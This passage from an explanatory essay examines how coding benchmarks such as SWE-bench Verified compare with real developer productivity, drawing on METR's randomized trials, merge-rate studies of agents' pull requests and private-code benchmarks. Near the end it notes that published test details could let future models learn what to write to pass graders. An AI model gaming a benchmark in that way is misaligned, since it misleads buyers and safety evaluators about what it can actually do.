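A randomized trial doesn't need hidden tests, so it can use whatever work developers were already going to do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and asked each for a list of real issues to work on. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each issue. The developers completed 246 issues, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

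The developers took 19% longer on the issues for which they could use AI. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the issues in the AI group, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers made before the coin flip. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could score over 60% on Verified, but that score measures something different from the trial. The benchmark records whether an agent working alone can pass the tests, while the trial recorded how long a person took to produce a change that the project would accept. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation and important tests or broke style rules. Finishing such a patch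 can take longer than writing the whole change from scratch, especially for someone who knows the code well. These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The results, published in February 2026, cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (METR, 2026).

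| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original 16** | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| **Ten of the original 16** | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| **47 new developers** | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't prove that AI saved time. But METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

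Surveys don't have this problem, but they rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Even these lower figures may be too high, because developers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

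METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which all participants had eight hours to do the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful on that task, but the pilot had no group working without AI. METR also chose a task whose result is a running time, which a computer can measure, so the pilot has the same bias towards gradable work as a benchmark.

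### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Agents also submit pull requests to public projects, whose maintainers accept or reject them for their own reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) covers 33,596 such pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
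|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Codex** | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| **Cursor** | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| **Claude Code** | 459 | 59.0% |
| **Devin** | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| **GitHub Copilot** | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex supplied almost two-thirds of the pull requests, so it dominates the average. Projects merged only 51% of those from the other four agents combined. Merge rates also varied by type of work, at 84% for documentation, 55% for attempts to speed up code, and 64% for bug fixes, which make up most of Verified's tasks.

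These figures are not rates of correct patches. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests from across the five agents and could classify 562 by the main reason for rejection. Of these, 228 had received no meaningful review, and 142 duplicated a change somebody had already submitted. Only 133 involved faulty code, which in 99 cases had failed the project's automated checks.

Acceptance doesn't prove quality either. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which covers the same number of pull requests from five agents, reports that half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour, while the median for Copilot's was 13 hours. A fast decision may mean that the change was small and obviously right, or that the person who asked Codex for it merged it without much review.

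The outcome of a pull request seems to depend more on who submits it than on what is in it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 64 characteristics of 40,214 pull requests by people and agents, and found that the characteristics describing the submitter mattered most to the outcome for both groups. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that AI use was associated with a lower merge rate for the developers who owned the most code in a project (73.2%, against 89.7% without AI) but a higher one for developers who owned none (84.8%, against 78.4%).

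Merge rates don't even rank the agents consistently. Codex is far ahead of Claude Code in the table, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first, with an estimated merge probability of 84.3% against 73.5% for Codex. These probabilities come from a statistical model rather than a simple count, and the earlier sample contained only 459 pull requests from Claude Code.

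Field data also leave out the attempts that people discarded. Someone who asks an agent for a change can reject a bad attempt or ask for corrections before opening a pull request, whereas a benchmark grades whatever the agent submits. This may partly explain why 71.5% looks better than the result of METR's maintainer study, in which maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests.

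### Private company code

Public projects may not resemble the software that most companies maintain. To build the benchmark in *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and built ten tasks from their engineers' work. The benchmark is unrelated to Lee's, which has a similar name. In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to invoices. The agent has to find out how each business on the platform handles tax, call an outside tax service where necessary, leave exempt customers untaxed and report each sale afterwards.

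Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and agent software eight times on each task, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

These figures are rough because there were only ten tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs. The margin of error is between 11 percentage points, if the runs were independent, and about 30, if all eight runs on each task had the same result. Fable 5.1's lead of four successful runs over Astra is therefore very weak evidence that it is better at these tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Astra scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1.

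The low scores also have several possible causes. The tasks span several services, the code is unfamiliar to the models, and the instructions leave details for the agent to discover. The graders may reject some good solutions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do because the code is private. Specific Labs requires that agents be able to find out any behaviour its graders check, but as with ExpertCrowd-SWE, the task author has to judge whether they can.

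Real-SWE still selects tasks that a program can grade. Epoch AI instead gave models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. One research organisation's tasks are not representative of all software engineering, and neither are Django's issues. But the result is evidence against the claim that a model with a top benchmark score can replace an engineer.

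### What the scores get right

The scores are still useful, and they have been most reliable at showing large improvements. GPT-4o's best score on Verified was 33.2% when the benchmark came out in August 2024, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 95.0%. Weak tests can't explain most of that rise, since Claude 4.5 Opus scored 58.0% on the stricter SWE-ABS tests and GPT-4o scored 16.8%. When OpenAI retired the benchmark in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), it wrote that Verified had at first given a strong signal of progress.

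Agents became more useful over the same period. Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials, and AI slowed this group down in the first trial but probably sped it up in the second. By early 2026, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Better agent software and more practice must have contributed, so the trials don't show how much of the change came from the abilities that Verified measures. But if higher scores had reflected only memorised fixes and lenient tests, there would be no reason to expect developers to benefit.

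Late-2026 evidence also suggests that the improvement is continuing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

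A score can also understate what an agent can do. Unfair tests reject good patches, and a patch gets no credit even if it needs only a different error message, which a developer could fix in a minute or ask the agent to fix.

Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that near-perfect scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. Models have since achieved such scores. The conclusion seems about right for well-known projects, although the share of issues properly fixed would be well below 95% if judged either by stricter tests or by maintainers. The evidence is weaker for private code, because the models can't have memorised it.

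### Who relies on the numbers

Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He worries that a manager will read "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganise a team around the model, without knowing that some of the tests check for things that aren't in the task descriptions.

Developers can be disappointed in the same way. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes someone who switches to a model with 92% on SWE-bench and gets the same results as before, or worse. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but companies that build coding agents report something similar. In *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's series of customer stories, Cursor staff say they built their own evaluation because public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions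 to new models. Cognition, which makes Devin, has its best engineers use each new model for a day and asks whether they would keep the code. "We trust no eval," one of its staff says in the same series. Both stories are marketing for Claude, though neither company gains much by admitting that benchmarks had misled it.

A day of real work includes tasks that no benchmark could grade, but it is a small sample, and the engineers know which model they are using. If a team tried a model on 20 of its own tasks and the model solved half of them, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a bad model but too large to choose between two good ones.

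AI companies also use scores in decisions about safety. OpenAI says that evaluations inform its decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A buyer loses money if a score is too high, but in a safety decision a score that is too low may be worse, because the company could release a model without noticing what it can do. Unfair tests can lead to this mistake by rejecting correct solutions, even though they seem harmlessly strict to a buyer.

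Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The trail would also include a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it fell short of this standard by publishing its overall finding without saying which tasks it considered broken.

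Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which need it most. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it was checked. Outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better programming, easier grading or chance.

If an audit trail publicly lists the unstated details that each test requires, future models could learn exactly what to write from it, so a benchmark should probably publish only totals for private tasks. The audit trail would help readers judge whether one model is better than another and how many issues an agent really fixed. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent can do an engineer's work would also need a description of what the benchmark leaves out and some evidence from the buyer's own projects.
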